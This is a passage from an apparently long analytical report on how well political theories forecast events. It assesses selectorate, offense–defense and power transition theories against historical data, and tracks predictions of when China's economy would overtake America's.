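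Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, built a measure of W from the data of V-Dem, a project that asks country experts to rate political institutions. They compared it with eight common measures of regime type on 30 policy outcomes. The new measure generally did better, among both democracies and autocracies, which answers part of the complaint that W is only democracy by another name. However, the theory's creators designed the measure themselves and chose it for this comparison. One of their criteria, the Akaike information criterion, partly corrects for testing on past cases by penalising each extra parameter, but it cannot show whether the relationship will last.

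A third project, *Behind the Throne* (Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues, 2025), used the judgments of about 1,000 experts to estimate directly the size and make-up of the coalitions behind roughly 2,000 regimes between 1789 and 2020. Autocracies have smaller coalitions than democracies on average, but autocracies vary widely, and their formal institutions explain only part of the variation. Knutsen and colleagues conclude that measuring W through institutions, as the 2003 book did, introduces considerable error. They also find that autocracies' coalitions grew during the twentieth century.

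*Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) uses these estimates and reports that regimes with larger coalitions last longer, even among autocracies alone. Regimes with more diverse coalitions also last longer. With the number of supporters held constant, an otherwise average regime that relies on a single social group has about a 10% chance of breaking down in the following year, compared with less than 4% for one that relies on ten or more. A larger coalition lowers the risk of a popular uprising but does not seem to lower the risk of a military coup.

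This need not contradict the prediction that leaders with small coalitions last longest, because a regime can outlast many leaders, as democracies do. Leader and regime survival are more closely linked in autocracies, where a new junta often means a new regime. Knutsen's team also counts broad social groups whose withdrawal would put the regime at risk, including people with no part in making policy, and these are far more numerous than the few whose defection would immediately topple a leader. So the best data on coalitions measure something slightly different from W. Like the other studies, this one estimates its probabilities from the historical record, so "the following year" refers to years that had already passed.

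### Coups that never happen

The theory gives a reason to expect poor forecasts of coups and revolutions. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith extended the model to include revolts. A threatened leader can cut back the public goods that help rebels organise, such as freedom of assembly, or provide more of them to calm people down. The choice depends partly on where the government gets its revenue.

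In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) examine how leaders change W. A leader who fears a revolt should enlarge the coalition, and one who fears a coup should purge it. If leaders act on visible signs of danger, the coups and revolts that do occur will tend to be the ones nobody could foresee. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimated the risk of each from the leader's health and experience, the economy and existing institutions, then used those risks to explain changes in W. The estimated risks explained later changes at least as well as actual coups and revolts did.

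Supporters' interests help to explain which regimes are unstable. In the square-root example with a selectorate of 2,000, a supporter's utility falls by almost half as the winning coalition, W, grows from 10 to 200, then rises slightly as W reaches 1,000. Supporters in a middle-sized coalition can therefore gain from a purge, if they survive it, or from liberalisation. So a forecaster could expect such a coalition to change without knowing in which direction. The same is true when the risks of a coup and a revolt are both high, since the leader must gamble on which is greater.

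Researchers could score these forecasts, whereas the tests described above all measure how well W accounts for the past. They could estimate the model on regimes up to 1990, state probabilities that W will grow or shrink in each later year, and compare the Brier scores with those of forecasts based on a democracy score, the base rate, and "no change". "No change" would be hard to beat, because Knutsen and colleagues find that coalitions differ much more between regimes than within one regime over time. (Bueno de Mesquita's separate bargaining model, with its reported accuracy of 90%, forecasts individual policy decisions and does not use W or S.) Even a good score would apply only to the range of coalitions that have existed, and automation could let a ruler govern with a smaller W than any in the data.

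## What does offense–defense theory predict, and how has it fared?

Offense–defense theory is about relations between states, while selectorate theory is mainly about what happens inside one. Its main variable is the offense–defense balance, which compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to defend successfully. When attack is easy, the theory predicts arms races, more wars and more conquest. When defense is easy, it predicts that weak states can survive next to strong ones. Anyone who could tell in advance which side a new technology favours could therefore forecast whether it will concentrate power or spread it.

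### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) gave the theory its standard form. No government stands above states, so each has to protect itself, and many ways of doing so make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could cut Germany off from its trade and colonies. So two states that want only to keep what they have can end up arming against each other.

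Jervis argues that the security dilemma is worse when attack has the advantage, which can happen in two ways. The first is that a state must spend more than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose one state adds $100 million of forces. If defense is cheaper than attack, its rival might restore its own security with $50 million, the first state might answer with $25 million, and the race would die out after the two had added about $200 million in total. If the rival instead needed $150 million, the first state would then need $225 million, and the race would speed up.

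The second question is whether a state with a given set of forces does better by striking first or by waiting. If striking first is better, a frightened state has a reason to attack even if it would prefer peace. In that case, states also expect wars to be short, so they arm early and form alliances in advance.

The dilemma also depends on whether offensive and defensive forces look different. A state that builds forts alarms nobody, while one that builds tanks might be planning either to invade or to resist an invasion. Jervis combines the two variables into four possible worlds:

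| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states must behave like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma is milder, and peaceful states can often all be secure. Most of history looks like this. |
| **Forces look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states get a warning when a rival builds offensive weapons. Jervis offers only a hypothetical example. | Doubly stable. Europe would have been here in the 1900s if its leaders had understood their weapons. |

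The table puts Europe before the First World War in the most dangerous world based on what leaders believed, but in the safest based on what their weapons could do. The theory's forecast for 1914 therefore depends on whether the forecaster uses leaders' beliefs or the weapons' actual capabilities.

States may also be unable to learn much from each other's weapons. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, accepts that the offense–defense balance affects the likelihood and severity of wars through its effect on deterrence, but argues that distinguishing offensive from defensive forces does not solve the security dilemma.

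### What sets the balance?

Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann's influential 1998 definition treats the offense–defense balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes this definition. If a defender has spent $1 billion and an attacker would need to spend $3 billion, the balance is 3:1. Higher ratios favour defense.

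Glaser and Kaufmann want to calculate this ratio assuming that both sides use their weapons as well as possible. This separates the effect of a technology from the skill of one army. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, illustrates the distinction with tanks. Many writers have held that tanks gave attackers the advantage in the 1930s, yet in the 1970s and 1980s analysts thought that defense had the advantage on the NATO–Warsaw Pact front, where tanks dominated. If Germany simply learned to use tanks before its enemies did, tanks may have changed the balance of power without much affecting the offense–defense balance. But a forecaster asking whether France would fall needed to account for German skill, which Glaser and Kaufmann deliberately leave out.

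The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that the outcome of a battle depends mostly on force employment, meaning the doctrine and tactics with which armies use their weapons. Van Evera's *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998) broadens the offense–defense balance to include diplomacy, such as whether other states will come to a victim's aid. Fearon criticized an earlier version of Van Evera's argument, saying that if the balance includes "defensive diplomacy", the theory comes close to claiming that war is less likely when states try to avoid it.

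Jack Levy had raised the underlying problem in a 1984 review of how writers used the concept of an offense–defense balance. Some meant the ease of taking territory, some the features of particular weapons, some the money each side had to spend, and some the advantage of striking first. A hypothesis that is plausible under one meaning can be false or circular under another, and Levy concluded that the concept was too vague to be useful for theory.

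### The First World War

Prussia's victories over Austria in 1866 and France in 1870 were quick and decisive, with fairly limited losses, and European leaders expected the next war to be similar. According to Jervis, this belief explains much of what they did before 1914. They sought allies in peacetime, because Napoleon III had wrongly thought in 1870 that he would have time to recruit Austria. They raised military spending sharply in response to their rivals. When the crisis came, each side believed that the first to move could disrupt the other's mobilisation and gain a lead the other could not overcome.

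In the First World War, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. If the armies had known this beforehand, Jervis argues, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory, and neither side would have felt pressure to strike first.

At the start of the war, each navy prepared to defend itself because everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal defenses made it impossible to attack an enemy fleet in port. In the same weeks, the same governments were aggressive on land, where they thought attack had the advantage. This contrast is good evidence that beliefs about the offense–defense balance affect how states fight, but weaker evidence that they cause wars. Jervis admits that the theory cannot easily explain why the same powers had avoided war in a series of earlier crises.

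In *The New History of World War I and What It Means for International Relations Theory* (2007), Keir Lieber also challenges the theory's historical premise. He uses newly available archives to argue that Germany's leaders knew the war would probably be long and bloody and chose it anyway to dominate Europe. If that is right, the theory's best-known case was not caused by a mistake about the offense–defense balance.

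Lieber had already tested the theory more broadly in *War and the Engineers* (2005), which examines railways, rifled guns and artillery, tanks, and nuclear weapons. Lieber found that the pursuit of power explained leaders' decisions better than the technology did. Four cases is a small sample, but it includes the ones that supporters of the theory cite most often.

### What the counts of wars show

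The First World War cannot settle the matter in any case. Fearon points out that it was the main source of the theory's hypotheses and also the main evidence for them, so it was bound to fit. His own test compares two periods, using Levy's data on wars between great powers:

| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars with great powers on both sides | 20 (0.14 a year) | 4 (0.04 a year) |
| Median length of wars involving a great power | 4 years | under 10 months |
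| Average great-power battle deaths in those wars | 152,000 | 38,620 |

Fearon judges the balance by how the wars went. Long wars of attrition between equals suggest that defense had the advantage, and short wars with decisive battles suggest that attack did. By that standard, defense was stronger in the first period, yet great powers fought each other more than three times as often then, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

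Fearon's explanation is that an advantage for attackers also makes war riskier. Suppose two states share a region, and each values a share *x* of it at √*x*, so that losing everything hurts more than winning everything helps. If a war would end in total victory or total defeat with equal chances, its expected value is 0.5, the same as holding 25% of the region for certain. Each state would then accept any deal that gave it at least 25%. If victory, defeat and a stalemate that leaves each side with half are equally likely, the expected value rises to 0.57, the same as holding 32% for certain. The chance of a stalemate makes war safer and more attractive, so the range of acceptable deals shrinks from 25–75% to 32–68%. An eighteenth-century king could fight on the edges of his territory with little fear of losing his throne, but after Napoleon, going to war more often meant risking the regime.

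The usual prediction holds in some formal models. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, analyses two states deciding whether to attack each other, and finds that as attack becomes easier, they move from a situation where peace is the only outcome to one where war is. Evidence is needed to determine which effect is larger, and Fearon's is thin. He compares only two periods, and wars between great powers have become steadily rarer since 1495, so anything else that changed in the same direction would also appear to explain the decline. The nineteenth century's wars might also have been short because leaders fought only when they expected to win quickly.

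Two later studies used more formal statistics and disagreed with each other. Adams (2003), in *Attack and Conquer?*, compared periods from 1800 to 1997 when technology favoured attack, defense, or deterrence (the ability to punish an attacker without being able to stop it). Among great powers and nuclear states, Adams found that technology was a "significant predictor" of which states attacked and which were conquered. Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-Defense Theory*, tested whether the number of wars and lesser military disputes across the international system changed with the offense–defense balance. Their results cast doubt on the theory and suggested that other theories of international relations have important explanatory power.

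The two studies could both be right, because Adams looked at the strongest states and Gortzak and colleagues at the whole system. A technology that makes it easier for one great power to conquer another might have little effect on the many disputes in which neither side seeks conquest. Like the tests of selectorate theory, both studies used past cases, so neither is a record of forecasts. The balance also changes only when an era of military technology ends, so even two centuries of data contain only a handful of changes to learn from.

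### Could anyone measure the balance before a war?

Some parts of the balance are easy to observe in peacetime. Distance and water make attack harder, and Fearon reports that 59 of the 67 wars between states since 1815 (88%) were between countries that shared a border or had less than 150 miles of water between them. Neighbours also have more to quarrel about, so the difficulty of attacking over distance cannot explain the whole pattern. It is also clear in peacetime that nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike make conquest extremely dangerous.

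The balance is much harder to judge for conventional weapons. Fearon's method of judging it by how wars went is probably the best available, but it works only after the fighting. The obvious substitute is to assume that the next war will resemble the last one, which is the "no change" rule applied to the balance. European leaders did this before 1914 and expected attackers to win quickly. Between the wars, Britain and France did the same, expected defense to dominate, and kept a relaxed military posture until Germany overran France in 1940. Historians remember these two cases because the rule failed, so we can't infer from them how often it fails, only that it can fail when the consequences are greatest.

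Present-day assessments tend to be conditional. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda use measures derived from Glaser and Kaufmann and conclude that drones can help Taiwan defend itself against China, provided that Taiwan buys them cheaply enough, can keep producing them and adapts its doctrine. Those conditions are largely matters of skill and policy, which a purely technological definition of the balance is meant to exclude. Nobody has shown that they can reliably measure the balance in advance for conventional war, so a forecast that depends on it should be much less confident than the theory's simplicity suggests.

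### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the offense–defense balance can change when both sides invest more, even if the technology and the ratio between their budgets stay the same. Most writers have treated the balance as fixed for a given technology. For example, a wall that covers half a border is nearly useless because attackers can go around it, so doubling its length to cover the whole border far more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and German forces exploited the gap.

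They model an invasion in which the attacker chooses where to strike and the defender has to guard every point. Take a front with ten points, and measure forces so that one unit is the most that can usefully fight at a single point. An attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through, and loses two units for every unit it destroys there. With two units each, the defender puts 0.2 at every point. The attacker puts one unit at each of two points, loses 0.4 at each, and gets 1.2 units through in total. Here is how the result changes as both armies grow:

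| Size of each army | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking force that breaks through | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

As opposing armies grow, the attacker benefits at first because it can exploit more gaps in the defense. The defender benefits later, once it has enough troops to stop a breakthrough at any point. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for "offensive-then-defensive". They argue that four conditions together are enough to produce it, though it can arise in other ways: well-defended points are nearly impossible to break, the attacker must break through somewhere to succeed, smaller forces leave gaps to exploit, and the defender can eventually cover every point.

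In missile defense, the defender probably cannot cover every point. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target and both sides fire ten missiles, two get through on average. If both fire 100, 20 do. More spending on both sides keeps favouring the attacker unless the defender can fill the air with so many interceptors that no path remains open. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile interceptors could do this, because they would get in each other's way. They think it is more plausible for swarms of defensive drones, which can hover and coordinate, but far from certain.

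### A hundred software flaws

Their other main example is the search for software flaws. An attacker wants flaws that the defender does not know about, called zero days. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same chance *q* of finding any one of them. The attacker can use a flaw only if it finds it (probability *q*) and the defender misses it (probability 1 − *q*), so the expected number of usable flaws is

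100 × *q* × (1 − *q*)

This is 9 when *q* is 0.1, 25 when it is 0.5, and 9 again when it is 0.9. If better tools raise *q* for both sides, attackers gain until each side finds half of the flaws, and defenders gain after that.

The result depends on several assumptions, and some matter much more than others. One is that the defender fixes every flaw it finds before the attacker can use it. In practice, many users install updates late. If the defender's fixes arrive in time for only half of the flaws it finds, the number of usable flaws becomes 100 × *q* × (1 − 0.5*q*):

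| Chance of finding each flaw (*q*) | Usable flaws, all fixes in time | Usable flaws, half of fixes in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 25.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.7 | 21 | 45.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 |

In the last column, better tools never start to favour the defender. In the model, that turning point exists only if more than half of the fixes arrive in time. A forecast that AI will eventually favour defenders in cyberspace therefore depends partly on an assumption about how quickly people will update their software.

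The formula also assumes that both sides are equally good at searching. If the attacker finds 90% of all flaws and the defender finds 50%, the attacker can use 45% of them. If those rates are reversed, it can use 5%. The formula also assumes that no new flaws appear during the search. If programmers add flaws faster than defenders find them, defenders may never reach the stage where further investment helps them.

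The formula also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, which makes the defender look worse off. Some flaws are easier to find than others, and both sides may use similar tools, so their discoveries are likely to overlap. If the correlation between them is 0.4, the number of usable flaws falls by 40%, from 25 to 15 when *q* is 0.5. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools might make the two sides' discoveries more alike than human searches do, which could offset some of the attackers' early gains.

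Counting flaws may also be the wrong measure, because an attacker may need only one. Such an attacker will almost certainly have a usable flaw whether *q* is 0.1 or 0.9. Even if both sides find 99% of the flaws, the chance that at least one usable flaw remains is about 63%. By this measure, defenders gain very little until they have found nearly all the flaws.

Researchers can estimate *q* before an attack, which they can't do for the balance on a battlefield. Two teams can search the same program separately and compare their lists. If each finds 30 flaws and nine are on both lists, each team has found 30% of what the other found, so *q* is about 0.3 and the program has about 100 flaws. If the teams use similar methods, their lists will overlap more and the estimate of *q* will be too high. The best study of rediscovery that Garfinkel and Dafoe knew of in 2019 was not conclusive, but it supported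 the view that attackers rarely find the same flaws as defenders. That would mean *q* was low, in the range where better tools for both sides help attackers. Human testers were also still finding flaws that automated tools missed. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so *q* has probably risen for both sides.

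## What does power transition theory predict, and how has it fared?

Power transition theory predicts that war between a dominant state and a rising one is most likely during a power transition, when the rising state catches up with the dominant one and overtakes it. Offense–defense theory instead predicts war from how easy it is to attack. Many people now apply power transition theory to China and the United States.

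The political scientist A.F.K. Organski set out power transition theory in *World Politics* (1958). Organski pictured world politics as a pyramid, with one dominant state at the top, a few great powers below it and many weaker states at the bottom. The dominant state shapes the rules of trade and diplomacy and benefits most from them. A state that grows strong later may feel that the rules give it less than it deserves. War over who runs the system requires a challenger that is strong enough to have a fair chance of winning and dissatisfied enough to try.

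Balance-of-power theory implies the opposite, that roughly equal states deter one another and the danger comes from a state with far more power than the rest. Williams notes in *The Balance of Power and War* that the two theories imply opposite policies. A government should match its rivals if a balance keeps the peace, but if transitions cause wars, the dominant state should stay well ahead and offer concessions to rising powers.

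### Why equality might lead to war

An example shows how strength and dissatisfaction work together. Suppose the winner of a war takes all the benefits of the international order, fighting causes each side losses equal to 20% of those benefits, and the challenger's chance of winning equals its share of the two states' combined power.

| Challenger's power relative to the dominant state | Chance of winning | Value of war to the challenger |
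|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 13% of the benefits |
| 80% | 44% | 24% |
| 100% | 50% | 30% |

A challenger that receives 20% of the benefits would gain from war if it had 80% of the dominant state's power, but not if it had 50%. One that receives 40% would not gain even if it were as powerful as the dominant state. Researchers in this tradition usually say that parity begins at 80%.

The example also shows a gap in the theory. At full equality, war is worth 30% to each side, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than 30%. The dominant state could avoid the war by raising the challenger's share from 20% to 35%. In *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), a set of reviews of a critical book by Steve Chan, Jack Levy says the theory lacks an account of bargaining.

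### The War Ledger's twenty cases

Organski and Kugler (1980), in *The War Ledger*, gave the theory its first thorough statistical test. They measured power by national output, compared the leading powers in successive periods between 1860 and 1975, and counted how often each pair fought a major war:

| Relationship between the two powers | No major war | Major war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
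| Equal, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Equal, one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

All the wars fell in the bottom row. If overtaking made no difference and the 20 cases were independent, the chance of that would be about 1.6%. But the cases are not independent. The same countries recur, and the book counts only four major wars: the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. Levy agrees with Chan that the first two do not belong on that list, because none of the states fighting them wanted to challenge Britain or the global order. Levy also disagrees with the theory's account of the world wars as a struggle between Britain and Germany for global supremacy. In 1914, Russia was the rising power that most worried Germany.

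Even taken at face value, the table gives only a 50% chance of war when one power overtakes another, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 81%. The book also treated a transition as a necessary condition for war between the leading powers, but Chan lists many great-power wars that happened without one. Levy points out that a transition could still make war much more likely without being necessary for it.

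Later researchers tested the theory on more cases. Around 1990, Woosang Kim extended the tests back to 1648 and counted the strength of each side's allies along with its own. Kim found that great-power war was more likely when the two sides were about equal by this measure. Douglas Lemke argued that the theory should also apply to minor powers, because each region has a small pyramid with its own dominant state and challengers. This added many more cases, and Lemke found that parity and dissatisfaction made war more likely in these regional pyramids too.

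DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, assessed the power transition research programme by the philosopher Imre Lakatos's standard, under which a programme is healthy if it makes new testable predictions rather than only patching over its errors. They judged it healthy on the whole and singled out Lemke's regional model as progress. They found signs of decline in its treatment of when wars start, who starts them and what causes them, the details a forecaster would most want.

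### Who starts the war, and when?

Organski argued in 1958 that the challenger attacks before it catches up. *The War Ledger* concluded that the challenger attacks after overtaking. In 2000, Ronald Tammen and colleagues, who worked within the same research programme, reported that the probability of war rises before the overtaking and falls after it. Given this disagreement, a forecaster who knew the exact year of a transition would still not know whether war was more likely before or after it.

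Levy finds it hard to explain why a challenger would attack early, since a rising state has good reason to wait until it is stronger. Deng Xiaoping gave China similar advice. The declining state has the opposite incentive and may start a preventive war, because its chances of winning fall each year. An attack by the challenger and a preventive war have different warning signs.

Dissatisfaction is just as hard to measure. Researchers have used how closely a state's alliances resemble the dominant state's, and the state's borrowing costs, but none of these measures is generally accepted. Most tests therefore leave dissatisfaction out, even though the theory predicts that satisfied states do not fight.

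The United States overtook Britain in economic output between 1875 and 1880 without a war. The theory's supporters say this was because the United States was satisfied with the British-led order. This may be true, but without an agreed measure of satisfaction, it is easy to call a rising state satisfied after it has kept the peace. The theory's forecast for China also depends on whether China is satisfied, which is disputed. Chan argues that China has mostly accepted the existing order and that the United States has tried to change it. Tadeusz Kugler, another contributor to DiCicco and colleagues, disagrees, citing China's naval build-up, its growing nuclear arsenal and its conduct in the South China Sea.

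### Twelve wars in sixteen rivalries

The best-known figure in this debate is twelve wars in sixteen cases, and it comes from outside the power transition programme. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, the list behind Graham Allison's book *Destined for War* (2017), covers cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Allison, of Harvard, popularised the phrase "Thucydides's Trap", which refers to the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens.

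Twelve wars in 16 cases give a base rate of 75%, with a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 93%. If the true rate were 48%, twelve or more wars in 16 cases would happen only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 93%, twelve or fewer would be equally rare. Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* explains that the project aimed to include every case since 1500. That would remove sampling error from a statement about the past, but a forecaster still has to use those 16 cases to estimate the chance of war in a new one.

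Deciding what counts as a case also takes judgment. In a review essay on *Destined for War*, MacDougall (2017) reports that until 2014 Allison counted 11 wars in 15 cases, and that one peaceful case later replaced another. The project's website also listed 14 further candidates, half of which had ended in war. Researchers at New York University (NYU GSAS) used the same question, method and literature and found 21 cases. They then dropped mainly religious or dynastic rivalries from both lists because they judged that these tell us little about the United States and China.

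| Set of cases | Wars | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison, 2012–14 | 11 of 15 | 73% | 45–92% |
| Allison, since 2015 | 12 of 16 | 75% | 48–93% |
| Allison plus the 14 candidates | 19 of 30 | 63% | 44–80% |
| Allison, without religious and dynastic rivalries | 10 of 14 | 71% | 42–92% |
| New York University, without them | 12 of 18 | 67% | 41–87% |
| Either list, cases under the post-war order | 0 of 2 | 0% | 0–84% |

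The choice among the first five rows hardly matters. If the right figure is 63%, a forecaster who says 75% adds only about 0.014 to the expected Brier score. The last row matters much more. Both post-war cases, including the Cold War, ended without direct fighting, and nuclear weapons are an obvious reason. If the true rate for nuclear-armed rivals is 10%, a forecast of 75% adds about 0.42. Two cases are far too few to establish the rate, so the forecaster has to rely on an argument about nuclear deterrence.

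*Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth* (Hanania, 2021) criticizes the case file for unclear definitions, omitted variables and selection bias. The project found its cases in historians' accounts, and historians may write more about rivalries that ended in war. If they recorded every violent rivalry but only half of the peaceful ones, there would be eight peaceful cases instead of four, and the rate of war would fall to 60%.

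*Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?* examines a possible omitted variable by sorting the same sixteen cases by whether alliances were involved. War followed in nine of the ten cases with alliances and three of the six without. If alliances made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about 12% of the time. Alliances may therefore matter, but sixteen cases are too few to be sure.

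The count also has no time limit. The rivalry between the Hapsburgs and the Ottomans lasted through much of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. If a typical rivalry lasts 50 years, a 75% chance of war amounts to about 2.7% a year, or 22% over the nine years to the end of 2035. The threshold for war, 1,000 deaths in a year, is low enough that a short naval battle could meet it.

Allison's case file also does not show that rising powers cause wars, because it includes no great powers without a rising rival for comparison. Only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 meet the project's criteria. According to Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, Allison agrees that his set of cases is too small for social scientists to draw regularities from it and says that its purpose is to explore a phenomenon.

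### Has China already overtaken the United States?

A forecaster who accepted the theory would still need a way to measure each state's power. The most common measure is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which averages a country's share of the world total on six items: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy use, total population and urban population. Researchers in the power transition tradition usually use gross domestic product (GDP) instead. They can convert it into dollars at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries.

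Michael Beckley argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that these are gross measures. A large, poor country uses most of its output to feed, police and protect its own people, and has little left to use against a rival. Beckley's proxy for net resources is GDP multiplied by GDP per person. Applying each measure to China and the United States gives these approximate results:

| Measure | China's power as a share of America's | Past the 80% line? |
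|---|---|---|
| CINC, 2007 | 140% | Yes |
| GDP at purchasing power, 2025 | 130% | Yes |
| GDP at market rates, 2025 | 64% | No |
| Beckley's measure, purchasing power, 2025 | 40% | No |
| Beckley's measure, market rates, 2025 | 10% | No |

Depending on the measure, China overtook the United States long ago, is approaching parity or is far from it. Williams observes that the measures correlate strongly, so replacing one with another seldom changes a study's results much. That is true across thousands of pairs of countries, but the choice of measure still matters for the United States and China, the pair that most interests forecasters. The Belfer Center concedes that no agreed measure of national power exists.

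### How much does relative power predict?

Researchers usually compare two states by the capability ratio, which is one state's CINC score divided by the sum of both scores. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well this ratio predicts the outcomes of militarized disputes, which range from threats of force to wars. They found it "barely better than random guessing".

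They then used machine learning to build a new measure, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score, from the same data. The method treats each of the six items as a separate predictor, rather than averaging them, and estimates the chance that one country would beat the other. DOE scores predicted outcomes an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio, but the ratio was a very weak baseline. If the ratio removed 1% of the error left by guessing, a tenfold improvement would remove 10%, leaving most of the uncertainty.

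Carroll and Kenkel also reran 18 earlier studies that had included relative power as a control variable. Replacing the standard measure with DOE scores usually improved the fit, including on cases outside the sample. The simplest measure of power therefore discards information that forecasters could use. A more complex method can recover that information when there are many disputes to fit it to, but there are far too few power transitions to fit such a method to them.

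In another replication, conflict was always most likely when the state receiving the fewest benefits had much more power than its rival. This fits the theory's claim about dissatisfaction but not its claim about parity.

Williams tests what predicts whether a dispute starts, rather than who wins it, on pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014, and gets opposite answers from two ways of arranging the data. When the model predicts which country starts a confrontation, stronger countries start more of them, as balance-of-power theory predicts. But when it predicts only whether a confrontation begins, pairs of similar strength have more of them, as power transition theory predicts.

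Williams does not know why the results differ, but both could be true. Suppose equal pairs have 20 confrontations in every 1,000 years, with each side starting ten, and unequal pairs have ten, with the stronger side starting eight. Then equal pairs fight more often, and in unequal pairs the stronger side usually starts the fight.

Relative power makes little difference in Williams's first model. Doubling a country's power relative to its neighbour's raises the odds that it will start a confrontation by about 6%, while sharing a border or being separated only by a short stretch of water multiplies the odds by about 23. This is a loose test of power transition theory, because the theory concerns the dominant state and its challenger, and the model has no measure of dissatisfaction. But it suggests that forecasters can tell little about whether two countries will fight from the balance of power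 alone.

### When will China overtake the United States?

In 1958 Organski predicted, mainly because of China's huge population, that it would become the most powerful country, and thought the only question was when. China remained very poor for the next twenty years. Kugler argues that government policy held back the economy until the reforms of the late 1970s. On this account, China had the potential, but the timing depended on decisions that could not be predicted from population figures.

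Since 2000, banks, consultancies and newspapers have published many dates for the overtaking. Most extrapolate trends rather than apply a theory of power. The forecasts below come from Goldman Sachs, *The Economist* and the Centre for Economics and Business Research (CEBR), a London consultancy. All use GDP at market exchange rates.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Date of overtaking |
|---|---|---|
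| Goldman Sachs | 2003 | About 2040 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2007 | 2027 |
| *The Economist* | 2010 | 2019 |
| CEBR | 2020 | 2028 |
| CEBR | 2021 | 2030 |
| CEBR | 2022 | 2036 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2022 | About 2035 |

Forecasters predicted earlier dates while China was growing fast and later ones when it slowed. *The Economist* assumed average growth of 7.75% a year in China and 2.5% in the United States, higher inflation in China, and a yuan that rose by 3% a year. Under these assumptions, China's economy would grow by about 11% a year relative to that of the United States, and would go from 40% as large to equal in nine years. In 2019 China's economy was about two-thirds as large.

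China's GDP peaked at roughly three-quarters of America's in 2021. After that, Chinese growth slowed, Chinese prices stagnated while American prices rose, and the yuan weakened. In October 2025, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) projected a ratio of about 65% for 2026. The forecast that China would catch up in 2019 was wrong, and the forecasts of 2027 and 2028 would now require China's economy to grow by about half relative to America's within a year or two.

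Forecasts of when China's economy would overtake that of the United States have been more accurate at purchasing power parity. IMF projections in 2011 implied that this would happen in 2016, and later estimates put the actual date between 2014 and 2017. The IMF forecast looked only five years ahead, began with a much smaller gap and did not depend on market exchange rates.

The remaining forecasts are extremely sensitive to small differences in growth. If China's GDP is 65% of America's in 2026, the date depends on how much faster it grows each year, after allowing for inflation and exchange rates:

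| China's annual gain on the United States | Date of overtaking |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2035 |
| 3% | 2041 |
| 2% | 2048 |
| 1% | 2069 |
| 0% | Never |

A change of one or two points a year in China's gain on the United States, which advanced AI might produce in either country's favour, can move the date of overtaking by decades. China lost ground between 2021 and 2026, so extending that trend implies that it will never overtake the United States at market exchange rates. Measured by purchasing power, China overtook the United States about a decade ago, and if Tammen and colleagues are right about timing, the most dangerous years have passed.

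## Do theory-based models win when political forecasts are scored?

Researchers have mostly tested power transition theory, selectorate theory, and offense–defense theory on wars that had already happened. In stricter tests on related questions, political scientists have forecast which countries will fall into civil war, how many people will die in fighting over the coming months, and what policy a group of governments will agree on. These tests let them compare theory-based models with simple rules and with models that use no theory. The theory-based models sometimes do better, but their lead is usually small and often depends on the scoring method.

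### Four variables and 80% accuracy

The best-known model of political instability comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) tried to forecast instability two years ahead. They counted 141 episodes of civil war, genocide, collapse of state authority or sudden moves away from democracy in about 7,500 country-years between 1955 and 2003.

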